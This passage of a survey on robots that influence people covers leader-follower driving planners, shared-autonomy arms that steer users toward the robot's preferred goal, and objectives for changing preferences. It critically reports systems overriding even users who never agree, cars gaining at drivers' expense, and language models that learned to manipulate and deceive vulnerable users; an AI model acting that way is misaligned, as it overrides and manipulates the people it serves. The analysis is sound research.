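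a* = argmax_a R_R(x, a, u*(x, a)),

u*(x, a) = argmax_u R_H(x, a, u).

Here a and u are sequences of actions over a short period, R_R is the car's total reward and R_H is the driver's. The second problem is nested inside the first because the car has to solve the driver's problem to evaluate its own plan.

The car influenced drivers in several ways that it had not been explicitly programmed to use. It merged in front of a driver to make them slow down, blocked two lanes so that they would move to a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that they would go first. A user study suggested that the car could change drivers' behavior as planned. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) later combined this planning with tests of the driver. They found that the car was more efficient than one that treated people as moving obstacles.

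In reality, the driver's best action depends on what the car will do, which depends on what the driver will do, and so on. As *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) explains, modeling the interaction as a leader-follower (Stackelberg) game avoids this infinite regress. The car moves first, and the driver observes its actions and responds. The formulas above go further and assume that the driver knows the car's whole plan for the period.

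The car does not have to try every plan. At the driver's best response, the slope of R_H with respect to u is zero. Differentiating this condition with respect to a gives

du*/da = −(∂²R_H/∂u²)⁻¹ ∂²R_H/∂u∂a,

which is how much the response shifts when the car changes its plan slightly. For example, suppose a driver wants to travel at 30 metres per second but also to match the speed a of a car that has merged in front. If R_H = −(u − 30)² − (u − a)², the best response is u = (30 + a)/2 and the derivative is 0.5. The car can make the driver slow down by 1 metre per second by slowing down by 2.

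### When the predicted response is wrong

This plan relies on the second term in the driver's reward. If the car slows to 20 metres per second, it predicts that the driver will slow to 25. A distracted driver who gives that term only a tenth of the weight slows to 29, so the gap between the cars closes almost twice as fast as predicted. An error in the assumed reward is more dangerous here than for a car that keeps its distance, because this plan is safe only if the driver reacts as predicted.

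*Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) notes that drivers will inevitably depart from the model. It lets the driver respond anew at every step, and uses a simplified long-term game to judge where each detailed short-term plan will lead. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* points to another source of error, which is that each car considers its influence on only one driver and treats everyone else's actions as fixed, because the nested problem takes so much computation.

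The game also makes assumptions about the driver's attitude. In *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026), if several responses are equally good for the follower, the leader expects the follower to choose the one that suits the leader best. This is optimistic, since a driver who is indifferent between braking and changing lanes has no reason to do what the car prefers. The driver may also not accept the role of follower. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025) allows for both sides acting as leader, each expecting the other to yield, and adapts the roles in its predictions.

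### Why influence fades

A model that correctly predicts a person's first response may fail later, because people learn from the robot's behaviour. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, tested a leader-follower car on 45 people online and 10 in a driving simulator. The car tried to slow each person down in 36 encounters, 12 each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The online participants watched the start of each encounter and chose whether to yield or pass.

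By the end, the online participants passed the car significantly more often on the highway and at the intersection. Their behaviour did not change significantly at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded even at the start. The drivers in the simulator got significantly farther along the road in all three settings. They had practised without the autonomous car until they reached expert-level scores, so this gain probably came more from learning about the car than from driving better.

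Some people learned to ignore the car and others learned to avoid it. Ignoring it makes sense if the car usually backs off. Suppose a driver loses 10 points by yielding and 100 in a collision. The driver should yield only if the chance that the car will not back off is above 10 percent. A driver who starts with no idea of this chance and sees the car back off in all n encounters might estimate it at 1/(n + 2), which falls below 10 percent after nine encounters. The car's merge then no longer influences this driver, although the driver's reward has not changed.

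### A strategy that changes

Sagheb and colleagues' solution is to model how people adapt. The person has a hidden strategy z, such as driving aggressively or defensively, and a hidden rule φ for changing that strategy in response to the robot. Both can change:

u_t = π(x_t, z_t),

z_{t+1} = g_s(x_t, a_t, u_t, z_t, φ_t),

φ_{t+1} = g_l(x_t, a_t, u_t, φ_t).

The function g_s describes the short-term reaction and g_l the long-term adaptation. For example, a driver may begin with the rule "become defensive when the car merges" and switch to "become aggressive when the car merges" after several merges. A robot that predicts this switch can give up one merge now to keep its influence later.

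The robot observes the physical state x but not z or φ, so its problem is a mixed-observability Markov decision process, a POMDP in which part of the state is visible. The hidden-goal MDP also has this form, but its hidden part stays fixed, while here the robot's actions can change the hidden part. The strategy z can represent, for example, a person's adaptability, which is how readily they switch to the goal the robot seems to be pursuing.

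Sagheb and colleagues show that two families of earlier methods are simplifications of this model. The leader-follower method treats z as the robot's planned actions, assumes the person knows them, and leaves out φ. Nothing is then hidden, so the problem reduces to the two nested optimisations. Other methods learn a latent strategy, a compact description of how the person is behaving, from repeated encounters. These methods keep z, hold φ constant and assume that the robot will learn all the hidden values at the next step, as in hindsight optimization. Both simplifications leave out the long-term change in φ, which may explain why the leader-follower car lost its influence.

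Solving the full model takes too much computation in many settings. Sagheb and colleagues therefore also derived a "one-step" approximation, in which the robot plans as if it will know the hidden values two steps from now. In this version, z is the person's reward and φ is the person's belief about the robot's reward. The robot maximises

λ H(φ_{t+1}) + Σ r_R(x),

so it earns more when the person is less certain about what it wants. Sadigh and colleagues' car earns reward for reducing its own uncertainty about the driver, while this robot earns reward for increasing the person's uncertainty about the robot.

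### Drones and cars over repeated encounters

In the first of two studies, 11 people walked back and forth across a room to build a tower of blocks while a drone crossed their path. Each person met a leader-follower drone 25 times and a one-step drone 25 times. The leader-follower drone always gave way when the person came within a fixed distance. The one-step drone switched at random between giving way early and giving way late.

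The one-step drone spent significantly less time reversing to let people pass, which Sagheb and colleagues interpret as greater influence. However, reversing time also depends on the drone's own rule, since a drone that waits longer before giving way may reverse less even if people walk no differently. People seemed to insist on going first more often as they got used to the leader-follower drone, but the increase in its reversing time was not significant.

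In the second study, 20 people drove alongside an autonomous car on a highway and at an intersection, with 30 encounters in each setting for each of three controllers. The first controller used the leader-follower method, the second used the same method with random noise added to its actions, and the third used a near-exact solution of the full model. All three influenced drivers at first, but only the third still did at the end. On average, drivers made less progress with it than with either of the others in both settings. It had fewer collisions than the others at the intersection, but about as many as the noisy controller on the highway.

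Participants rated the full model's car as less predictable than the other two. Random noise did not have the same effect, so preserving influence seems to take more than small variations in speed and steering. The study does not show how much of the full model's advantage came from anticipating the drivers' adaptation and how much from being hard to predict. Thirty short encounters are also much less experience than a commuter would have with autonomous cars or a user would have with a wheelchair-mounted arm.

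### Influence that works against the person

Sagheb and colleagues call a new robot policy influential if the person behaves differently in response and the robot's expected total reward rises. This definition excludes changes in behavior that don't help the robot, but it does not require that the person benefits.

In the driving studies, the person usually ended up worse off. The car earned more when the driver went slower, while the driver scored more for going faster. Apart from the penalties for collisions and leaving the road, the driver lost a point for every point the car gained. Sagheb and colleagues describe the car's aim as safe driving, and a city might have good reasons to slow traffic, but the reward contained no speed limit or measure of safe speed. The car therefore gained by slowing down even a driver who was already going slowly.

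In an assistance game, the person and the robot share a reward, so influence that raises the robot's true expected reward also raises the person's. A robot arm with a different reward could meet the definition of influence without helping the person. Suppose a designer rewards the arm for reducing joystick use, because less steering usually means less effort. The arm could then earn reward by resisting the person's steering until they stop trying to reach the left bottle, even though it is still their goal.

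The definition also leaves out side effects. Sagheb and colleagues warn that cars which repeatedly merge in front of human drivers may make those drivers more aggressive. Their robot accounts for this only if the aggression lowers its own future reward, so aggression aimed only at other people would not change how it acts.

Keeping people uncertain is also a poor fit for assistance. Being hard to predict helped the drone because it and the person were competing to cross first. A person who shares control of an arm needs to know what it is about to do to be able to correct it, and most of the users in Chen and colleagues' study preferred an arm that let them feel its intentions. Participants in the driving study also said they had to change their behaviour more with the full model's car. Sagheb and colleagues took this as a sign of success, but it would mean more work for someone trying to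 pick up a bottle.

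## Influencing which goal the person pursues

*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot arm that may try to change the person's goal. If the person seems willing to change, the robot heads for the goal it ranks highest to get them to follow. If the person insists on another goal, the robot switches to that goal to keep their trust.

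Nikolaidis and colleagues argue that users are not always right about their goals. Someone may choose an unstable grasp that makes the arm drop the bottle, or stack a heavy item on a fragile one. They may also choose a bottle that is too heavy, or one whose position the robot is less certain of. A robot that takes the person's goal as given will help with all of these choices.

### How the person's goal changes

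Suppose the person wants the left bottle and the robot ranks the right one higher. The person's goal g is fixed in the hidden-goal problem, but here it is a hidden state that can change after each of the robot's moves. These changes follow the bounded-memory adaptation model, which Nikolaidis and other colleagues published in 2016 for a person and a robot carrying a table together. The model builds on Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, that people often lack the time and mental capacity to make perfectly rational decisions.

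In this model, the person remembers only the last k steps and uses the robot's moves in them to judge which goal the robot is pursuing. If g_R is a goal the robot might have, the person's belief in it is

P(g_R | last k steps) ∝ Π P(a | x, g_R),

where the product runs over the remembered steps. If g_R differs from the person's own goal, they switch to it with probability α, their adaptability:

P(g′ | g, g_R, α) = α if g′ = g_R, 1 − α if g′ = g, and 0 otherwise.

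If the two goals are the same, nothing changes. Since the person may be unsure what the robot is doing, the full transition rule averages over the possibilities:

P(g′ | g, α) = Σ P(g′ | g, g_R, α) P(g_R | last k steps).

Suppose k = 1 and the person expects the robot to move as the softmax model predicts at β = 1. After a move to the right, the person believes with probability 0.88 that the robot is heading for the right bottle, so they switch with probability 0.88α. A move forward fits both bottles equally well, but the person still switches with probability 0.5α. In this model, an ambiguous movement can therefore change the person's mind, which seems unlikely in practice.

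Nikolaidis and colleagues found k = 1 sufficient for their task because most participants who changed their preference were reacting to the robot's previous move. The rule requires people to recognise the robot's goal from its motion, which they often cannot do. *Legible Shared Autonomy* therefore proposes that the arm exaggerate its movement towards the goal it has inferred, while Chen and colleagues use resistance.

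### Estimating the goal and adaptability together

The robot knows neither g nor α, so it keeps a probability for every combination of the two. After it has moved and the person has responded with a push u, it updates this joint belief:

b′(α, g′) ∝ P(u | x′, g′) Σ P(g′ | g, α) b(α, g),

where the sum runs over the person's possible previous goals. The sum predicts how the goal may have changed, and the factor in front compares the prediction with the push. The model assumes that α stays the same throughout the task.

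Suppose the robot is certain that the person wants the left bottle and considers α values of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 equally likely. It then moves right. The person's next push has the following effect under the softmax model with β = 1.

| Person's push | Belief that the person now wants the right bottle | Average estimate of α |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Forward | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Right | 0.85 | 0.68 |

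A push to the left suggests that the person still wants the left bottle and is hard to influence. A push to the right, even an accidental one, suggests that they no longer want it and are easy to influence.

A forward push favours neither bottle, yet the robot's belief in the right bottle rises from 0 to 0.44. The whole increase comes from the robot's move and its assumption that some people will follow. If the robot moves right again and the person pushes forward again, the belief reaches 0.55. Javdani and colleagues avoided such feedback by using only the person's pushes as evidence. Here the robot's moves have to count as evidence too, because they may change the person's goal. But if the robot overestimates α, its belief that the person has switched to the right bottle will rise too quickly.

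### The penalty for disagreement

When two partners carry a table and push in opposite directions, the table doesn't move, so a robot rewarded for finishing the job has a reason to give way to a stubborn partner. In Nikolaidis and colleagues' version of shared autonomy, however, only the robot's actions move the arm, and the robot treats the joystick input as information. A robot rewarded only for reaching the better bottle would therefore ignore the joystick.

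To prevent this, they added a penalty. The robot receives 11 for reaching the bottle it ranks higher and 10 for reaching the other, whichever one the person wants at that point. Every step before that earns

−0.32 × P(g_R ≠ g | last k steps).

The penalty depends on how likely the person thinks it is that the robot is pursuing a different goal. If the person wants the left bottle, the penalty in the softmax example is 0.28 for a move to the right and 0.16 for a move forward. The forward move also brings the arm closer to both bottles. In *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017), the arm makes this forward move first, to see whether the user follows or keeps pushing left. Once the robot is confident that both are pursuing the same goal, it copies the joystick input.

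A simplified case shows what the numbers imply. Suppose the robot knows α, the person always recognises the robot's goal, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones. The right bottle is n steps away, and the robot goes there whatever the person does. It pays the penalty on the first step, and on each later step only if the person has not yet switched. The expected cost is

0.32 × (1 + (1 − α) + … + (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹) = 0.32 × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ)/α,

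or 0.32n if α is 0. Insisting gains 11 − 10 = 1, so it pays whenever this cost is below 1.

| α | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | 6 steps | No limit on steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 1.28 | 1.60 | 1.92 | grows without limit |
| 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.05 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

At α = 0.5, the robot expects more reward from insisting on its preferred bottle than from giving way, however far away the bottle is. At α = 0.25, this holds when the bottle is up to five steps away, and at α = 0, up to three. The robot will therefore override even a person who never agrees (α = 0) once the arm is within three steps of that bottle. Discounting later rewards would make the robot give way sooner, because the penalties come before the reward.

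Nikolaidis and colleagues saw such overrides in simulation. Users with α = 0 should always have ended at the bottle worth 10, but their average reward was higher. Some pushed forward at first, and by the time the robot had inferred that they were stubborn, the arm was already close to the other bottle and kept going.

A larger penalty would protect stubborn people better but reduce the robot's influence on everyone else. With a penalty of 0.6 per step, the robot would override a person with α = 0 only on the last step, but it would insist for at most two steps with a person at α = 0.5. With a penalty above 1, it would never insist, even with someone certain to switch, because the penalty for the first step alone would exceed the gain.

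### The table-clearing study

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the model with 51 people, who used a joystick to make a robot arm clear two bottles from a table. After two practice sessions, each participant chose which bottle the arm should take first. The experimenters then gave the other bottle the higher reward. Each participant did the task three times with one of three robots:

- The fixed robot always went to the bottle with the higher reward.
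- The assisting robot inferred the person's goal and helped with it. It used the same model, with α set to 0 and equal rewards for the two bottles.
- The mutually adapting robot used the full model.

With the mutually adapting robot, 12 of 16 participants went to the robot's preferred bottle at least once, and 9 did so in the final trial. The 12 are best compared with the 2 of 17 participants who changed goals in any trial with the assisting robot. Only one of the participants who changed gave a reason unrelated to the robot, so the robot's behaviour seems to have caused most of the switches.

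Participants also rated their trust in the robot on a five-point scale. The mutually adapting robot averaged 3.94, significantly higher than the fixed robot. The assisting robot scored highest, but not significantly higher than the mutually adapting robot. In ratings of how well the person and the robot had collaborated, the mutually adapting robot averaged 3.91, again significantly higher than the fixed robot and not significantly different from the assisting robot.

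Nikolaidis and colleagues conclude that their robot influenced people while retaining a high level of trust. But the lack of a significant difference in trust does not show that influencing people left their trust unchanged. The standard error for the mutually adapting robot was 0.18, and if scores for the assisting robot varied about as much, the study could easily have missed a half-point difference.

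The instructions complicate the comparison with the fixed robot. Participants with the assisting and mutually adapting robots were told beforehand that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. Those with the fixed robot received no such warning, even though it ignored their inputs completely, so some of their lower trust may have come from surprise. The warning alone cannot explain why participants switched goals, since those with the assisting robot heard it too and hardly ever switched. But it may have made people more willing to follow a robot that did resist them.

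Neither bottle was actually better, because the experimenters assigned the higher reward after the participant had chosen. The performance score recorded only which bottle the arm reached, so the fixed robot got the maximum score by definition. The study shows that a robot can get many people to switch, but it did not test whether switching made them better off.

### What the model assumes about the better goal

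The robot's ranking of the goals is an input to the model, and the person's actions cannot change it. In *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis and colleagues defend this by describing the robot as an "equal partner". They argue that it may have information the person lacks, so it should maximise its own reward instead of the person's. In the assistance game, by contrast, the robot and the person share a reward that only the person knows.

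The person's preference affects the robot's choice only through the penalty. Suppose they want the left bottle because it contains medicine they need now. Its reward is still 10, and the robot learns about the urgency only from how long they keep pushing. If they stop because pushing seems useless, the penalty stops too, just as it would if the robot had convinced them. α therefore measures whether people go along with the robot, whatever their reasons. Raising the reward for the right bottle from 11 to 12 would make the robot insist for up to six steps against someone who never agrees, even though nothing about the person had changed.

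Some of the examples used to argue for influencing the person's goal do not require changing it. Javdani and colleagues treat grasps as different ways of reaching the same object, so their robot could avoid an unstable grasp by giving it a high cost. If the person wants both bottles cleared, the order may also be only a means to that goal. The case for changing the goal is strongest when the person's choice would make the task fail however it was carried out. Whether the robot's ranking of goals should then override the person's is a separate question about authority.

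Javdani and colleagues hold the goal fixed because they think the system should adapt to the user and be solely responsible for inferring the goal. They acknowledge that the adaptability model is more general, but point out that it is computationally intractable for continuous states and actions. The table-clearing robot had only 520 states, one for each combination of 52 observable states, five values of α and two goals. The number of observable states also grows quickly with k, because each includes the robot's recent actions.

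Assuming that the user's goal is fixed also has a drawback, because a user who changes goals must first provide enough new input to outweigh the evidence for the old one. *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (2024) shows that this delay can be arbitrarily long with the kind of assistance Javdani and colleagues use.

Nikolaidis and colleagues' rule only partly solves this problem, because it lets people switch only to the goal the robot seems to pursue. Suppose the robot is moving left and the person decides on the right bottle for reasons of their own. In the softmax example, the rule gives this change a probability of at most 0.12 per step. If α is 0, the probability is zero, so a very stubborn person cannot change their mind at all in this model.

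### Telling the person what to do

A robot can also ask the person to change goals. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) extends the model to speech by adding a second hidden parameter for each person, compliance, which is the probability that they follow a spoken command. The robot plans when to act and when to speak, and gives way if the person resists both its actions and its commands.

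In an online experiment, 151 people watched videos of a robot and chose which way to turn a table that they and the robot were carrying together. One direction was better because it left the robot's sensors facing the door. The table started slightly turned toward the worse direction, to make that direction look closer. Each person's α had been estimated in an earlier round by dividing the number of switches by the number of disagreements, so someone who switched after the fourth disagreement had an α of 0.25.

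| How the robot tried to influence people | Participants who adapted (%) |
|---|---|
| Movement only | 60 |
| Movement and "I think I know the best way of doing the task" | 79 |
| Movement and commands such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise" | 100 |

Commands worked significantly better than either alternative. The difference between the other two was not significant.

This study analyzed trust more carefully than the table-clearing study, using an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen margin, here half a point on a five-point scale. Trust with commands was equivalent to trust with movement alone. The test could not establish equivalence for the robot that claimed to know best. This means a loss of trust is possible but not shown, although Nikolaidis and colleagues interpret the result as a loss.

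The comments suggest a problem. One participant wrote, "he thinks that he knows better than me". In a follow-up with 52 people, the robot no longer said "I think", and 90 percent adapted, which was not a significant improvement. In both versions, the robot claimed to know the best way without giving a reason, and participants could not check this. The results are therefore weak evidence of how people would respond to a reason they could judge for themselves, such as "my sensors need to face the door".

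*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) comes closer to representing why a person changes. It models collaboration as a leader-follower game in which the person chooses what they consider the best response to the robot's last action. That choice can change as they learn what the robot can and cannot do, and the robot may fail on purpose to teach them. In a repeated table-clearing task, teams did better with this robot than with robots that assumed people would adapt completely. If someone stops handing the robot heavy bottles after seeing it drop one, this model can represent what they learned, whereas α would describe only their willingness to follow.

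### When insistence makes people stubborn

With a fixed α above zero, the longer the robot insists, the more likely the person is to have given in. At α = 0.25, the probability is 76 percent after five steps. But people may lose patience and become harder to influence.

*Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty* (Mahmud, Li and Wang, 2025) models this loss of patience. A person and a mobile robot carry an object through gaps between obstacles and may prefer different routes. The robot scores each route by its length and its risk of collision, which is higher for narrow gaps. People may misjudge both, for instance by exaggerating small risks. Since the robot does not know how the person misjudges them, it considers a range of possible misjudgments and calculates P(o), the probability that the person prefers route o.

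At each step, the person's discomfort D grows by the probability that they prefer a route the team is not following. Their stubbornness is

φ = φ₀ exp(D/η),

where φ₀ is the initial value, at most 1, and a larger η means a more tolerant person. While φ is 1 or less, the robot leads and chooses the route that minimises

(1 − φ) × robot's cost + φ × person's estimated cost.

The person's view therefore counts for more as their patience runs out. Once φ passes 1, the robot starts to follow the person and does not lead again.

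Suppose φ₀ is 0.1 and the probability that the person prefers another route stays at 0.5. The robot then hands over after about 23 steps if η is 5, 48 steps if it is 10.5 and 69 steps if it is 15. Mahmud and colleagues used these values of η to represent sensitive, average and tolerant people. They had shown 20 participants videos of a robot leading the way and asked when they would stop following it. The same participants had looked at pictures of obstacle courses and estimated how likely they were to choose each route. The model ranked the routes in one new course in the same order as the participants.

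The rest of the evaluation was simulated. In one course, the person and the robot started with different preferred routes. With η at 10.5 or 15, the robot handed over after 42 or 66 steps. By then the team had come so far along the robot's route that it had the lower cost from where they stood, so the person preferred it too. The average cost was 1,767, compared with 2,280 when the robot followed the person from the start. With η at 5, the robot handed over too early to have much influence, and the cost was 2,214.

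These costs come from the robot's own formula, so any route the person preferred for other reasons counted as worse. By this measure, a robot that always led would probably have done at least as well, but the cost comparison did not include one. The participants watched a video and never carried anything with a robot, and someone holding one end of a heavy object may lose patience much sooner.

Group data make it hard to tell whether a robot's insistence makes people more likely to give in or more stubborn. Suppose people's adaptability, α, is spread evenly over the five values from 0 to 1. The most adaptable people tend to switch first, so the average α among those still insisting on their own goal after three disagreements is only 0.12, down from 0.5 at the start. Those people seem to have grown more stubborn, although no individual has changed. An experiment would have to follow the same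 people through repeated disagreements to distinguish this effect from a real change in individuals.

A robot can also detect stubbornness by measuring how hard the person pushes. Schneider, Straky and colleagues (2024), in *Reacting on human stubbornness in human-machine trajectory planning*, consider a robot that accompanies a patient through a hospital. The robot estimates stubbornness by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1: the force of the push, as a fraction of a set maximum, and how closely the robot is already following the person's previous request. Someone who pushes hard against a robot that has already complied therefore counts as very stubborn. The robot yields more to stubborn people and leads more with compliant ones.

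The only test was a simulation in which a person walking down a corridor wanted to avoid a puddle. The person's simulated force did not change in response to the robot, so the test could not show whether the person and the robot would reach agreement. Force is also a risky measure in care settings. A frail patient may push weakly while wanting very much to go another way, and the robot would treat the weak push as willingness to follow.

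### Limits on influence

Later planners add explicit safety conditions. In *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model*, an autonomous car tries to persuade another driver to let it cross an intersection first. The driver has a hidden role, either leader or follower, and tends to switch to the opposite of the car's apparent role. The probability of switching serves a similar purpose to α. The car considers four possible futures, one for each combination of the driver's current role and their role after reacting, and must keep the probability of a collision below a set limit. The driver's final goal, to cross quickly and safely, does not change.

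*Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) lets a robot arm influence a person as much as possible, as long as it always has a safe way to respond. The arm might reach for an object first so that the person takes another, but only when it could still avoid a collision if the person reached for the same one. To plan this, the robot predicts how its uncertainty about the person will change as they react. Both methods have been tried only in simulation.

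Ghose and colleagues object that Pandya and colleagues' approach assumes people are uncertain and open to influence, which is unrealistic when someone is confident about their goal. A safe way out does not address this objection, because it prevents the arm from hitting a person who refuses to change goals but does not stop it from taking the object they wanted.

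## Deciding which of the person's goals should count

A robot that can change what a person wants can earn a high score either by helping the person reach their goal or by leading them to a goal that is easier to reach. The table-clearing robot worked from its designers' ranking of the bottles, but the same problem arises when the score comes entirely from the person. The standard assistance game rules out this problem by keeping the person's reward fixed.

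### The incentive to change the goal

In a hypothetical version of the two-bottle example, with invented numbers, the arm brings the person several drinks, and the person rates each one by what they want at the time. The left bottle is behind a jug and slow to fetch, so someone who wants it rates it 6. The right bottle is easy to fetch, so someone who wants it rates it 10. The person starts out wanting the left bottle. If the arm brings the right one, they rate it −2 but get used to it, and want the right bottle from then on.

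Over n drinks, always bringing the left bottle earns 6n, and always bringing the right one earns −2 + 10(n − 1) = 10n − 12. The totals are equal at three drinks, and from four drinks on the robot earns more by changing the person's goal. The robot records 28 for four drinks from the right bottle, but by the person's original goal they would be worth −8. Better inference would not help, because the robot in this example already knows what the person wants.

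There is some evidence that trained systems find such strategies. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to earn approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. Deceiving someone to win approval differs from changing what they want, but both can raise a system's score when it can influence the reactions that determine that score. A robot arm that manipulated only vulnerable users could pass a test that only averaged results over users.

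### A decision process with changing rewards

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, define a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) for such cases. It extends an ordinary MDP with a set of possible reward parameters θ, which here stand for everything that affects how the person judges an outcome, including beliefs and emotions. The transition rule is

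T(x′, θ′ | x, θ, a),

so the robot's action can change both the world and the person's judgement. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ(x, a, x′), which can rate any step, even one that happens while the person has a different θ. The model can therefore represent someone who objects now to something they would welcome later.

A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every θ that the person could come to have. A policy influences the person if θ changes differently than it would if the robot did nothing. Unlike Sagheb and colleagues' definition, this definition of influence includes side effects that bring the robot no reward. Sagheb and colleagues point out that the model is limited because its rule for how θ changes is fixed, while real people may come to react differently to the same influence.

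The main example is Bob, who uses a system that can show him conspiracy theories. Seeing them makes him a believer, and he returns to his original state when the system does nothing. He rates the system's actions as follows.

| Bob's state | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −100 | 10 |
| Believer | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the system scores each step by Bob's rating at that time and adds up the scores. Over H steps, always showing the theories earns −100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2), and doing nothing earns 10H. With two steps, doing nothing scores higher, 20 to 0. With three, showing the theories scores higher, 100 to 30, and its lead grows with every further step. Over three steps, the original Bob would rate showing the theories at −300, and the believer would rate doing nothing at −300, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

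Giving the original Bob's objection more weight when the system has longer to influence him may not settle the conflict. The believer could raise his own ratings for the same reason, and Carroll and colleagues see nothing that would stop the two from repeatedly raising their ratings to exceed each other's.

### Eight ways to choose

The designer has to decide which θ to use to rate each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and the table shows what the assistant should do under each one for Bob and for a second person, Derek. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike the life. Bob and Derek both start in their original state.

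| Objective | Preferences that rate each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at that step | Influence | Leave alone |
| Final | Those the person has at the end | Influence | Influence |
| Initial | Those the person had at the start | Leave alone | Influence |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the robot | Leave alone | Influence |
| Constrained real-time | Current ones, if they develop as they would without the robot | Leave alone | Leave alone |
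| Myopic | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Leave alone | Influence |
| Privileged | One set that the designer selects | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | All reachable ones, compared with inaction | Leave alone | Leave alone |

The real-time objective encourages influence whenever later ratings make up for early objections. The final objective encourages it even more, because early objections do not count. Under this objective, converting Bob raises the score even if the system acts only once. The argument for the final objective is that people often judge best in hindsight, but this assumes the robot has not influenced their later judgment.

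Using the initial preferences removes the reward for making someone easier to please, but it locks in old preferences. If Bob starts as a believer, the system keeps him one even if he begins to change his mind. This objective can also encourage the system to influence the person. Making Derek a poet scores well by his original ambition, although he then rates each step at −10.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate both problems with a robot in Overcooked, the soup-making game. In their scenario, the person comes to enjoy whichever job they do more often. Someone who cares only about delivering soup gets one bonus point per dish, while someone who cares only about onions gets three per dish, because each soup needs three onions. Under the real-time objective, the robot has an incentive to block the plates until the person switches to onions. Under the initial objective, it has an incentive to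 stop someone who cares about delivering soup from ever putting an onion in a pot, in case they start to like it.

The natural-shifts objective allows for changes that would have happened anyway, so it is less prone to lock-in. But it does not reward helping people improve on those changes, and it still favors encouraging Derek, who would have kept his ambition. The constrained version prevents influence by definition, but it forbids almost all action, and in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples it permits only doing nothing. The myopic objective cannot reward influence for its later benefits, but it allows influence that has immediate benefits. The privileged objective works well if the designer selects the right preferences, but which preferences are right is the question it was supposed to answer. Pursuing those preferences can also change the person so that they no longer hold them.

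ParetoUD, short for Pareto-unambiguous desirability, accepts a policy only if it scores at least as well as inaction under every reachable θ. It then rejects any of these policies that another one beats under some θ without doing worse under the rest. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that inaction always qualifies, so the rule would often recommend it. The rule does recommend inaction for Bob, but not in general. Carroll and colleagues also describe Taylor, who cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Every version of Taylor prefers either career to remaining stuck, so the rule permits pushing Taylor towards either one and rejects inaction.

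The drinks example shows a different weakness. Suppose bringing nothing scores 0, and someone who wants the right bottle would rate the left one −2. Over four drinks, ParetoUD forbids always bringing the left bottle, because a person who had come to want the right one would rate that −8. Bringing the left bottle three times and the right one once would pass, since the original person would rate it 16 and the changed person 4. The person therefore cannot get the bottle they want every time, because of a preference that only the robot could have created.

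### Why adding preferences to the state is not enough

Treating θ as part of the state, like the position of the arm, does not let a designer avoid the choice. A single reward function for the enlarged state still has to assign a number to each step, and the person's preferences before and after the step may imply different numbers. Using the current preferences gives the real-time objective again. Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary MDP can represent any rule for scoring a whole sequence of events, by storing the history in the state and giving the full score as the reward at the last step. But the designer must choose the rule first, and the conversion gives no reason to prefer one rule to another.

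The real-time objective can even override a preference that the original and influenced versions of the person share. In another of the paper's examples, the original person rates inaction 5 and influence 0, while the influenced person rates inaction 25 and influence 20. Both prefer inaction by 5 points. Over ten steps, inaction earns 50, while influencing the person for nine steps and then stopping earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. Influence earns more because the influenced person rates both options higher. Adding the ratings assumes that they are on the same scale.

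The ratings may also leave out what matters most. Diana is scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She objects to the nudges when tired but is glad of them once she has energy. Carroll and colleagues give her the same ratings as Bob. Many people would accept nudging Diana but object to turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, yet a rule that uses only the ratings must treat the two cases alike.

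*Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a review of robots that adapt to their users, treats influence as manipulative or not depending on whose interests it serves. This test helps distinguish a trainer from a system built to maximise engagement. It is harder to apply when the influence changes the goals the user would use to judge their own interests.

### Holding the goal fixed in the model

Many of the shared autonomy systems described earlier plan as if their actions cannot change the person's goal. This assumption is the simplest safeguard and needs no theory of how preferences change. In the drinks example, such a robot predicts a rating of −2 every time it brings the right bottle, so it always brings the left one.

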